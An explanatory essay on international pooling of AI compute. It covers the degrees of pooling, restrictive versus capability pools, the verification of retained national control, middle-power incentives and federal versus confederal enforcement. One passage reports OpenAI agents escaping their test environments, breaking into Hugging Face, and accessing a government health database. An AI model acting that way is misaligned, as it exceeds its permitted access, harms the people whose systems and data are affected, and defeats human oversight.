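# International pooling of compute and the verification of retained national control

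## What pooling compute means and what a member state keeps

Compute means the specialised chips, and the data centres that house them, on which developers train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In an international compute pool, several states jointly fund, own, allocate or supervise these chips and data centres, while each keeps control of its own taxes, borrowing and armed forces. Small pools exist for scientific computing. Larger ones for frontier models, the most capable models of the day, are still proposals, though politicians have begun to call for them. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to combine their computing power so as to depend less on the United States and China, GZERO Media reported in *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*.

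A state that joins a compute pool gives up some control over computing hardware, which governments now guard. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) described governments investing in domestic compute, subsidising access to it for certain sectors and controlling its flow to competing countries. How much control a member gives up depends on the design of the pool, and whether it actually keeps the rest has to be checked separately.

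### Training, running and the cost that states can share

Developers train a model by feeding it very large amounts of text, images or other data while software adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it until its answers improve. These strengths, called weights, are numbers, and a finished model is in practice a file of them. Anyone with a usable copy can run it. The first stage of training, which uses the most compute, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts. Running the trained model, known as inference, also takes compute each time someone uses it.

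Analysts often measure compute in H100 equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

The economic case for pooling is that states can share the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people use it. The cost of running the model rises with each user. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running to printing copies. Suppose that training a model costs *F*, that serving one user costs *c*, and that a state has *u* users. Alone, the state pays *F* + *cu*. In a pool of *n* states with equal shares, it pays *F*/*n* + *cu*. It saves *F*(1 − 1/*n*)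 on training, however many users it has, and nothing on running the model.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies, projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from roughly half a billion in 2025. Ten equal partners would pay $660 million each. The projection is uncertain. It assumes that costs grow 2.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI now estimates 3.5-fold, which would bring the cost to about $21 billion by 2028 from the same starting point.

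Counting only a single training run also understates *F*, because developers spend heavily on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If those proportions held, a project that produced only one model, from a $6.6 billion run, would spend between $29 billion and $69 billion on development. A pool that follows the leaders might skip some of the exploration, so that its final run takes a larger share. MiniMax's figure fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu regard three data points as inconclusive.

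The cost of running models, which states cannot share this way, is also large. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that the American developer Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that newer "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute at the time of use. A state that shares only training therefore still needs its own machines to run the models. The formula also assumes that *F* stays the same as partners join, which is not always true of joint projects. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes the F-35 fighter programme as a model for an allied AI project and concedes that the programme is notorious for running over budget and behind schedule.

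### Four degrees of pooling

States can share compute lightly or almost completely. Four degrees cover most of what exists and most of what people have proposed:

1. Lending machine time: each state keeps its own data centres and gives some of their hours to a common task, as in the research collaboration between GENCI, France's national supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol.
2. Owning a machine jointly: several states pay for one installation and divide its hours, as in EuroHPC, through which the European Union and 38 participating countries fund supercomputers in several member states, by the count in Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*.
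3. Running a joint model project: the partners decide together what to train and share the resulting model, as Abecassis and colleagues propose.
4. Putting all frontier training under one body: members forbid it everywhere else, as in the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*.

The French–British collaboration works on federated learning. Each site trains on its own data with its own machines and sends out only the changes to the model, which a coordinator averages into one common version. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as pooling learning without pooling hardware, and identifies as a weakness that the only sanction against a participant who misbehaves is exclusion. So far the collaboration is evidence about a technique, and nobody has yet trained a frontier model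 across borders in this way.

Building a model jointly requires more agreement than owning a supercomputer jointly. Co-owners of a supercomputer can each run what they like in their own hours, so they need to agree on little beyond the timetable and how to split the costs. Partners in a model project must also agree on what to build, who may hold the weights and what anyone may do with them. Abecassis and colleagues leave the decision about use to the founding members, who could license the model, run it centrally and give members access, or release it openly.

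A project can also move from one degree to another. Belfield's allied partnership starts with a pilot, grows with investment and later absorbs the remaining projects. A state that signs up for a joint model could be part of a near-monopoly some years later, so the rules for changing the pool's purpose matter when it joins.

### Capability pools and restrictive pools

The proposals have two different aims. A capability pool gives its members models or capacity that none of them could afford alone. In a restrictive pool, members also agree not to train the most capable models outside the pool.

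The partnership Abecassis and colleagues describe is a capability pool. It assures members access to a frontier model and makes them less dependent on foreign suppliers that might cut them off. It works whether or not American and Chinese companies continue as before. If one member also runs its own national project, the others lose little more than some money and talent.

MAGIC is a restrictive pool. Hausenloy and colleagues want a single secure facility to hold a monopoly on advanced AI because they expect unchecked development to endanger everyone. They suggested banning training runs outside the facility that exceed 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure a run's size. OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, took about twenty times that many by Belfield's figures. A later and more tentative proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop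 AGI should look like* (2026), would also give one project a monopoly, in fact or in law, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The version in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sets a second condition, that the project must make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship.

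A government can join a capability pool for what it receives. In a restrictive pool, it gives up the right to build alone and benefits only if the others really stop, so a single hidden training run can defeat the purpose. The prohibition also rests on the assumption that dangerous models need conspicuous amounts of compute. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that better algorithms would weaken this assumption, and they propose lowering the threshold over time. Belfield says that his scenarios would lose much of their motivation if developers learned to spread training over many sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that such methods have already reduced many projects' dependence on large central facilities.

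One institution can serve both purposes. MAGIC, for example, would distribute scientific benefits to its members partly to induce them to accept the ban. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) instead proposes two bodies, one to spread access to advanced AI and another to give safety researchers compute and models. A state could then join the first without taking on duties under the second, which is attractive to the state but less so to anyone who wanted to offer access in exchange for restraint.

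### Federation and confederation

Any pool needs a common body, whose powers can be federal or confederal. In a confederation, the common body acts through member governments, which carry out its decisions but keep their own finances and armed forces. In a federation, it can directly make rules for people and companies and collect money from them. A federation usually also has its own treasury and army.

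To stop a training run at a company's data centre, a federal body would send an order to the company and could fine it for disobeying. A confederal body would send the order to the government of the country where the data centre stands, and that government would decide whether to pass it on. If the government refused, the common body could enforce the order only by acting against a state with its own police and soldiers.

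Real unions mix the two forms. The European Union makes regulations that bind companies directly, but it gets most of its budget from member governments and leaves the armies to them. The proposed MAGIC would also mix them. It would have the most complete degree of pooling, yet member governments would order their own cloud companies to block forbidden runs and would verify one another's enforcement. The amount of compute a pool holds is therefore a poor guide to its constitution. A useful comparison has to consider each power separately: who makes the rules, who pays, who inspects and who can use force.

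### Four powers over one data centre

The control a member state retains over pooled compute consists of four powers: to use the compute, to refuse a use of it, to halt a use already under way, and to take the compute back. "Sovereignty" is too imprecise a word for this control because a state may have some of these powers and lack others.

Suppose four states take part in a shared data centre with 100,000 chips, about the number that the European Union plans for each of its AI "gigafactories". The host state supplies the land, the electricity and the police. A co-owner has paid for a third of the chips. The host and the co-owner each hold a digital key, and a joint training run can start only if both have approved it. A lender has sent 20,000 of its own chips under a contract that allows it to recall them. A customer has bought a tenth of the machine hours.

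| Member | Use | Refuse | Halt | Take back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Yes | Yes, with its key | Yes, by cutting the power | Yes, by seizing the site |
| Co-owner | Yes | Yes, with its key | No, the key works only at the start | No |
| Lender | Yes | No | No | By contract, if the host lets the chips leave |
| Customer | Yes | No | No | No |

The co-owner can use its key to refuse a run, but the key cannot stop a run that has already started. A run may last for months, and if the co-owner learns something alarming partway through, it would need a shut-off switch or a key that the machines require again at intervals. The lender holds the strongest legal title of the four, but it depends entirely on the host's customs officers to let its hardware leave.

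The host holds all four powers because the building is on its territory, and its power to halt threatens everyone else's power to use. How much the host would gain by seizing the site depends on whether the chips are locked. Belfield describes multiparty control, under which chips begin a frontier run only after every party has approved the work cryptographically, so a host that seized the site could not use the hardware. Belfield lists this among chip features that still need research and development. Without such locks, the host would get working machines.

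A state can send a chip home, but it cannot recall model weights that others have already copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about models whose developers publish the weights. Copies can also protect a member. If the customer in the example holds the weights of the joint model and has enough chips at home to run it, it can keep using the model even after the host cuts the power. If the pool runs the model centrally, the customer loses access to the model when it loses the connection.

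### Checking in both directions

Verification means checking that a party does what it has agreed to do, and in a compute pool it runs both ways.

The pool must check whether its members have delivered the chips they promised and, if it is restrictive, whether anyone is training a forbidden model elsewhere. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) called computing power one of the most promising targets for verification, because even developers can establish little about the inner workings of their models. Chips are physical objects, and few companies make them. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each item covered by international nuclear export rules.

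A member that co-owns machines in another country also wants to check that they are running the job it approved, that it receives the hours it paid for, that nobody has copied the weights and that its shut-off switch still works. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign compute provider could cut off access, plant vulnerabilities or manipulate a model's behaviour, and they advise partners to rely as little as possible on machines in non-member states. Much of that danger remains within the partnership, because each machine is in one member's territory and is foreign to the others. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that better hardware security and verification could make it much harder for a provider to exploit its physical access.

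The two kinds of checking can conflict. Inspectors who look closely enough to rule out a hidden training run may also see what a government's intelligence service or weapons laboratory does with its chips. A state that shuts them out protects its secrets but denies everyone else that assurance. Governments considering a pool face three questions: whether states would accept one, how federal and confederal designs for running it compare, and whether states can keep national control under the inspection it requires.

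## Why a state would join a pool or stay out

A government considering joining a compute pool compares membership with the best it could do outside. The United States has more chips than any other country and could carry on alone. A country with almost no compute could rent American models or download Chinese ones. The choice is hardest for the states in between, which Abecassis and colleagues call "AI bridge powers" and most other writers call middle powers. They have researchers, money and some data centres, but not enough to sustain a frontier programme alone.

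For a middle power, a capability pool is partly insurance against losing access to foreign AI. Suppose that a serious cut-off would cost the state *L*, and that membership lowers the yearly chance of one from *p* to *q*. Membership also brings other benefits worth *b* a year, costs *d* a year in dues, and provokes retaliation from outside powers that costs *r* a year on average. The state gains from joining if

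(*p* − *q*)*L* + *b* > *d* + *r*.

A government that minds sharing control would add that drawback to the right-hand side. Much of the dispute over pooling is about how large these terms are.

### What the middle powers could pool

In October 2025, the United States had about 1,079,000 H100 equivalents and China had 231,000, according to Epoch AI data cited by Abecassis and colleagues. The other six members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) had 79,000 between them. Pooling every chip would have given them 7.3% of the American total and about a third of the Chinese total.

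An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and developers commonly get around 40% of that in training. At this rate, the six countries' 79,000 H100s could still repeat the GPT-4 training run, of about 2 × 10^25 operations, in a little over a week. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the countries would have to stop all other work on the machines during the run. Jupiter, a German supercomputer that serves researchers and companies across Europe, has 24,000 chips, roughly 30% of the six countries' total if each counts as one H100.

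American capacity has since grown quickly. Epoch AI more recently estimated the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which is more than the October 2025 count for the whole United States and 19 times the count for the six other countries. The comparison is rough because the 2025 count covers only the clusters that Epoch AI had identified.

| Holder | H100 equivalents | Compared with the US count of October 2025 |
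|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2025 | 1,079,000 | 100% |
| China, October 2025 | 231,000 | 21% |
| G7 without the US, October 2025 | 79,000 | 7% |
| Seven planned EU gigafactories, at 100,000 H100-class chips each | 700,000 | 65% |
| Colossus 2 alone, 2026 | 1,500,000 | 139% |

The gigafactories would change Europe's position, especially if they used newer chips. With chips twice as powerful as the H100, the seven gigafactories would hold the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, nearly as much as Colossus 2. None exists yet. Abecassis and colleagues expected five by 2027, but Clubic's *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* gives 12 November 2026 as the deadline for bidders to apply.

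Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, compared with $6.6 billion for a leading training run. The cluster costs more because its owner pays for all of it at once, while each run uses only part of its working life. Ten equal partners would pay about $2.1 billion each for the cluster. Europe already hopes to raise more than the cluster's full price. Clubic gives a target of €30 billion for the gigafactories, largely from private investors, but spread over seven sites that is about €4.3 billion each. To build one leading cluster, a pool would have to persuade most of the candidate hosts to give up their own sites.

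### Dependency, weakness and the June suspension

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers must choose between dependency and weakness unless they form a multinational partnership. A state that adopts American or Chinese AI systems depends on governments that could copy its sensitive data, withhold the best versions, worsen the terms of trade or end the service. A state that limits its use of these systems keeps more freedom but falls behind others in productivity, science and arms. They argue that only a partnership would give a middle power frontier AI at a bearable cost without exposing it to American or Chinese leverage.

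The danger of a cut-off was mostly hypothetical for American allies until June 2026. US export controls had for years targeted the chips and tools behind AI but left foreigners free to use the models, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a method for bypassing Fable's safeguards, though their letter gave no details.

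Access returned less than three weeks later. Fortune (2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls, and said it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. By then the order had overshadowed discussion of AI at the G7 summit in France. Newsday reported that President Macron welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the measure "strictly nationalist".

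The suspension is weaker evidence for a pool than it first appears. American customers lost the models too, Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the interruption was short. In the inequality, *p* turned out to be higher than most allies had assumed, but the loss from this cut-off was probably small. Anton Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, still draws a bleak lesson from it in *The Moonshot* (2026), arguing that officials had a domestic cybersecurity problem in mind and barely considered the allies. If so, better relations with Washington would not have prevented the cut-off, and an ally can hardly negotiate in advance over a dispute that has nothing to do with it.

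A pool that held the weights of its own model could have kept working through such an order, but it would still have depended on American hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that sufficient computing power in practice means chips produced by US companies, and that their plan assumes continued access to them. Chips that a member has already installed would normally keep running after an export ban, so the pool would depend on the United States for each new generation of hardware rather than for daily operation. Members would have time to respond to a ban, but only a few years if the leading developers keep replacing their machines.

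### Reaching the frontier and staying there

Sceptics doubt that a pool of middle powers could reach the frontier, and they doubt even more that it could stay there. The Blueprint projects that the price of a leading cluster will grow 1.9-fold a year. If that continued after 2028, the price would pass $39 billion in 2029 and $74 billion in 2030. Split among ten partners, each share would rise from $2.1 billion in 2028 to $7.4 billion in 2030. Parliaments would have to approve the increase each year before they knew whether the last machine had produced a competitive model. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the projection's method has significant limitations, and they cite a much higher forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expected clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

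They reply that a pool need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France built models close to the frontier for less money, and a pool could concentrate on reliable systems for industries that cannot tolerate errors. They also expect a pool to attract talent, since they count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. But this figure does not show where those researchers would move, and it includes people who left Canada or France long ago and now earn very large salaries in California.

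Leicht is doubtful for commercial and political reasons. He argues that even rich companies struggle in second place, citing Meta's troubled AI laboratory and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which now rents computing power to Anthropic. States might accept losses that investors would not, and Leicht thinks committed governments could plausibly find the energy, talent and funds. But they would have to do so under American pressure, and their voters might turn against the expense. He expects Washington to draw members away one at a time, for instance by offering the United Kingdom large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. As a remedy, he proposes that members commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance.

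Retaliation can matter more than dues, as an example with invented losses shows. Suppose ten members buy the $20.6 billion cluster and replace it after four years, so each pays about $515 million a year for hardware. If a serious cut-off would cost a member $10 billion, and the pool brings no other benefit, joining pays once it lowers the yearly chance of a cut-off by a little over 5 percentage points. If joining also brought a one-in-ten chance each year of trade retaliation costing the member $20 billion, the pool would have to lower the chance of a cut-off by about 25 points. Canada has reason to take this risk seriously. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on its goods if it concluded a major trade deal with China, according to Global News' *Canada-Germany AI declaration signals further drift away from U.S*, though he has made no such threat over a compute pool.

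No supplier can switch off an open model once a state has downloaded it, so open models also make a pool less attractive. Abecassis and colleagues give two estimates of how far such models trail the best closed ones. Their table of alternatives says more than six months, while another part of the memo says three months for some capabilities. If the lag stays at three months, a state would be paying billions for a small lead. They doubt it will, because security agencies in the leading countries will probably press developers to stop releasing their strongest models. They also point to licence restrictions, such as the ban on most military uses in the licence for Meta's Llama models.

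A state that distrusts both suppliers and partners can back a domestic company. On 29 October 2026 Canada announced an investment of C$1.6 billion, about €1 billion, in the Toronto developer Cohere, Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported. That sum would cover more than a tenth of the projected $6.6 billion training run, but much less than a tenth of the cluster. In return Canada received shares, a promise that Cohere would keep its headquarters in the country and a commitment to spend C$1.7 billion on infrastructure. Few states could expect such terms from a pool hosted abroad. However, such sums may not be enough for Cohere to compete at the frontier.

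### Answers to Macron's call

Macron told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that countries unwilling to become vassals of the United States or China should pool computing capacity and investment to build an advanced open-source model, according to The Brussels Times. An open model would limit what the partners could keep for themselves, because outsiders could use it without paying, but it would also make the offer more attractive to poorer states.

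Two months later, nobody had formally announced the coalition, according to Infokava's *Macron floats a "coalition of independence" from the US*. The article, which relayed an interview in TIME, listed Canada, Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia as possible members around a European core. Macron's term ends in May 2027, and polls suggest that the far-right leader Marine Le Pen could succeed him. A partner committing money for ten years has to consider whether the next French president would honour the plan.

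BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* reported that Canada joined EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, on 30 October, and that its researchers and companies can now apply for time on the Jupiter supercomputer. Canada already contributed indirectly to EuroHPC's budget through the European research programme Horizon Europe. The Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canada would be open to adding its own planned supercomputer to the network. According to Clubic, Leicht considers shared computing power one of the most obvious ways for middle powers to cooperate in the near term, but he adds that Europe and Canada still depend on the United States, where companies are building clusters that draw about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

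Canada and Germany had already signed a declaration on AI in February that included expanding secure computing infrastructure. According to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026), they have also promised up to C$150 million and €100 million respectively to LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montréal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI. Part of the money will pay for LawZero's own computing infrastructure.

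On 2 December France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg went further by launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit laboratory that will run on public computing time and industrial contributions. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reported that the seven states were studying a contribution of 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, equal to about 11,400 chips running continuously. If the chips were H100s running at the same 40% efficiency as before, a year's allocation would cover about seven training runs the size of GPT-4's. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, it would be worth $200 million, or 3% of the projected cost of the leading training run of 2028.

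EFAI relies on lent machine time, the lightest of the four degrees of pooling. The founders have not said which sites will supply it or how the states will divide the burden. The laboratory plans to work on simulation and models of the physical world, among other subjects, so it does not compete directly with the American frontier developers. AMD, an American chip company, is one of its founding partners. The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, not all of it in cash. On launch day, Google announced $17 billion for one new data-centre complex, according to a headline on UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026).

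Governments have been more willing to share information than to share computers. In November Canada signed a France-led declaration on common risk management and early warning of serious AI incidents, which Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and several American companies had also endorsed. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* described the declaration as non-binding. Signing required almost nothing of a government, so the signatures are weak evidence of who would pay for a joint machine.

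### The United States and Pax Silica

The United States has less reason than any other state to join a capability pool. Pooling with the other six members of the G7 would have added 7% to its compute in October 2025. It does not need their money either, because the projected $20.6 billion cluster would cost less than 7% of what American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General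 Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The United States has built a coalition on its own terms, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners. According to VOA (2026), these were the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration commits the signatories to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, energy systems and computer networks, but it does not put any country's compute under shared control.

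The signatures may affect who joins a rival pool. Leicht thought South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom were unlikely to join a middle-power project reliably, and all three signed. So did Australia, which he had placed in the likely core with the European Union and Canada. Of the six countries named as possible members of Macron's coalition, four (India, Singapore, South Korea and Australia) are now on the American list. The reported terms don't forbid a signatory from sharing a supercomputer with France. But Business Standard reported a State Department warning that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica" while they work substantively on a competing vision for AI. The warning was about choosing between American and Chinese initiatives, and it is unclear whether a French-led pool would count as a competing vision.

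The United States might still join a pool because its partners control supplies that American companies need. The Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines, and Japan and South Korea hold important positions in the semiconductor supply chain. If these countries made supply conditional on a share of control, the United States would have to bargain. But the partners would risk a trade war, and Pax Silica already gives Washington much of their cooperation without that condition.

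American suppliers might also need to restore trust. Foreign governments that fear a repeat of what happened in June will pay less for American AI and build less on top of it. A treaty that gave them a share in the machines, or usable copies of the weights, would be harder for a later president to reverse than a promise of access. It would make the United States a more reliable supplier, and the United States would probably prefer to lead the project, as in the allied partnership that Belfield modelled on the F-35 programme.

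Fear of AI itself could lead the United States towards a restrictive pool, which would have to include China. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. If US officials concluded that the AI race was likely to end in disaster, they might value mutual restraint more than a lead. They would get better terms while the United States was still ahead, and China has been narrowing the gap. For now, Trump's stated view is that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is hard to reconcile with mutual restraint.

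### China and its new organisation

China has its own developers and, by the 2025 count, about three times the compute of the G7 excluding the United States, so a capability pool with poorer countries would bring it few chips. These countries are more useful to China as customers and diplomatic supporters, and it can win them over by releasing open models and financing projects. Business Standard, citing AidData, a research lab at an American university, reports that China has given grants and loans for projects that use or enable AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries.

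In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Members hope for a voice in setting AI standards. As described so far, the organisation does not own or allocate compute. Beijing presents it as open to all. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says China takes this welcoming tone because it needs to court other countries, whereas Washington already has a network of allies.

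A restrictive pool would affect China differently. China is behind, so it would benefit if the leader really stopped. It would lose if the agreement froze the existing order, or if inspectors examined its military data centres while American laboratories advanced in secret. China and the United States have not come close to such an agreement. In September they discussed an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was still not in operation when they prepared for their November summit, according to VOA. A warning channel would not require either country to give up any chips, so the delay suggests that shared control is a long way off.

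### States with little compute

A country with almost no compute gives up little national control by joining a pool, since it has few machines to place under anyone's authority. It can offer electricity, land or minerals instead. Its alternatives to joining have improved because the two powers compete for its favour. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of the Chinese organisation three weeks later. It has also signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data centre valley". It was not among the nine partners that signed the November declaration.

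Indonesia, which has nickel and copper, also wants to belong to both camps. The Saudi start-up Humain built a platform on an open Chinese model while the kingdom bought chips from Nvidia. These governments respond to the choice between dependency and weakness by depending on two rivals at once and counting on each to restrain the other, an approach that Abecassis and colleagues rate less highly than a partnership. It works only as long as both rivals tolerate it, and the State Department's warning suggests that Washington may not do so for long.

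For poor states, whether a capability pool is worth joining depends on its dues and access rules. Many could not afford an equal share of a frontier cluster, while a small share might buy only hours on a distant machine and no influence over its use. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung warned at the General Assembly that AI could deepen inequality between countries, and he proposed a global hub that would involve development banks. Such a hub could spread benefits without asking poor countries to co-own hardware. If a restrictive pool paid these countries to promise not to train frontier models, most would be giving up a right they could not exercise. Their participation would still matter, because a developer trying to evade the rules could move its chips to a country outside the pool.

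### Coal, steel and the army that France rejected

In the 1950s France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed treaties to pool their coal and steel industries and their armies, all of which they had used to fight wars, but only the first plan took effect. All six ratified the Coal and Steel Community, which put both industries under a common authority from 1952. In May of that year they also signed a treaty for a European Defence Community, which France had proposed. It would have had a common army, a common budget and a board of commissioners to run it. Four of the six ratified the treaty and Italy delayed its decision. On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to abandon the debate, which ended the project.

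The alternatives open to each state explain much of why the coal and steel pool was formed and the European army was not. Both West Germany and France gained by joining the pool. Without it, West Germany faced continued Allied controls on its heavy industry, and France would soon have lost its ability to supervise Germany's recovery. The proposed army offered them less equal terms, because France would have had to merge much of its existing army, while West Germany had no army and would have gained a share in one. Britain, which might have balanced a rearmed Germany, stayed outside. By 1954 Stalin was dead and the Korean War was over, so the danger that had prompted the plan seemed less pressing. West Germany's entry into NATO in 1955, with national forces and agreed limits on its weapons, quickly provided an acceptable substitute.

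American pressure did not save the treaty. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had warned in December 1953 that its failure would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy in Europe. A middle-power compute pool would lack even this support and might face American opposition. Still, one parliamentary vote is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since the debate would have continued if 28 deputies had changed sides.

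Whether a resource is civil or military only partly explains whether states will share it. Coal and steel were the raw materials of armaments, and Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, proposed pooling them to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible". Under that pool, however, each government still commanded its own soldiers and could still equip them. The defence treaty would have taken away much of that command. It also prohibited members from producing war materials without a permit from the commissioners. This prohibition covered nuclear fuel in more than small quantities, which gave French officials who wanted an atomic bomb good reason to object.

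EuroHPC and EFAI are closer to the coal and steel pool. Their members share some machines for research and industry and use the rest as they like. A pool that ran its members' military models, or forbade them to train frontier models elsewhere, would be closer to the defence treaty, and parliaments would probably resist it for similar reasons. But compute can be switched to military use much faster than steel. A steelworks needs other factories, and months of work, before its output becomes tanks. The operator of a data centre can switch from drug research to cyberweapons by loading different software, and the building looks the same from outside. A parliament that approved a civil pool would therefore want to know what prevented it from becoming a military one.

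The six governments later compromised on another technology with both civil and military uses. In 1957 they signed the Euratom treaty, which pooled civil nuclear research and fuel supply but exempted material in military use from inspection. France ratified the treaty and tested an atomic bomb in 1960. A capability pool could easily adopt the same exemption, because its members lose nothing essential if a partner runs military models on its own chips. The exemption would be a problem for a restrictive pool, because the exempt data centres would be the obvious place to train a forbidden model.

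## Federal and confederal ways of deciding

A restrictive pool that discovers a forbidden training run has to order either the host government (if the pool is confederal) or the company running the machines (if it is federal) to stop it. Alexander Hamilton made the classic argument for addressing people directly in *The Federalist 15* in December 1787, while he was campaigning for the new American constitution. He blamed the weakness of the existing union of thirteen states on its practice of making laws for governments rather than for individuals.

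### Hamilton's case against laws for governments

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, Congress could demand soldiers and money from the states but could not raise either directly from citizens. Its demands were binding in theory but in practice were "mere recommendations", which each state followed or ignored as it pleased.

Hamilton thought this was bound to happen. A law needs a penalty for disobedience, and he saw only two ways to impose one, by using courts to punish people or armies to coerce states. A court may rule against a state, but if the state still refuses to comply, only force can carry out the ruling. A union that makes laws only for governments therefore has to either fight a member that commits a serious breach or leave the breach unpunished.

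He also explained why governments would disobey. The rulers of each state would judge every measure for themselves by its effect on local interests, usually without the information that had persuaded the common council. Members of a group also worry less about their reputation than individuals do, because they share the blame. Disobedience also spreads, as it did when states that had met their obligations saw others doing less, asked why they should carry more than their share, and gradually withdrew their support.

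Requiring many governments to act makes failure likely even when each is fairly reliable. If thirteen governments each carry out an order 95% of the time and decide independently, all thirteen do so only 51% of the time (0.95^13). Real governments watch one another, and if Hamilton was right that they imitate each other's refusals, each government's compliance rate would fall below 95% after the first few refusals.

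Hamilton was an advocate, and in this essay he drew mainly on one failing union. Later essays in the series found similar weaknesses in the Greek and Dutch confederations, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation*. A compute pool would also have a penalty that Hamilton's two kinds leave out, because it could withhold something the member wants, such as machine time.

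He also conceded that independent states could sensibly form a league for limited purposes if the treaty settled every detail in advance, "leaving nothing to future discretion", though he warned that states often broke such treaties. Much of a capability pool's work could be settled this way. The founders of EFAI, the European laboratory launched in December, could fix how many chip-hours each state must contribute and check whether it delivers them. But a treaty cannot specify in advance which training runs to stop, because nobody can yet tell which ones will turn out to be dangerous.

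### One order, sent to a ministry or to an operator

Suppose a pool's common body decides that a run on 100,000 H100-class chips must stop. In a confederal pool, the body notifies a ministry. Officials examine the evidence, ministers decide whether they agree, lawyers look for a power in national law to stop the run, and the government then instructs the operator. In a federal pool, the body notifies the operator directly and sends the government a copy of the notice. The operator must stop at once or pay a fine.

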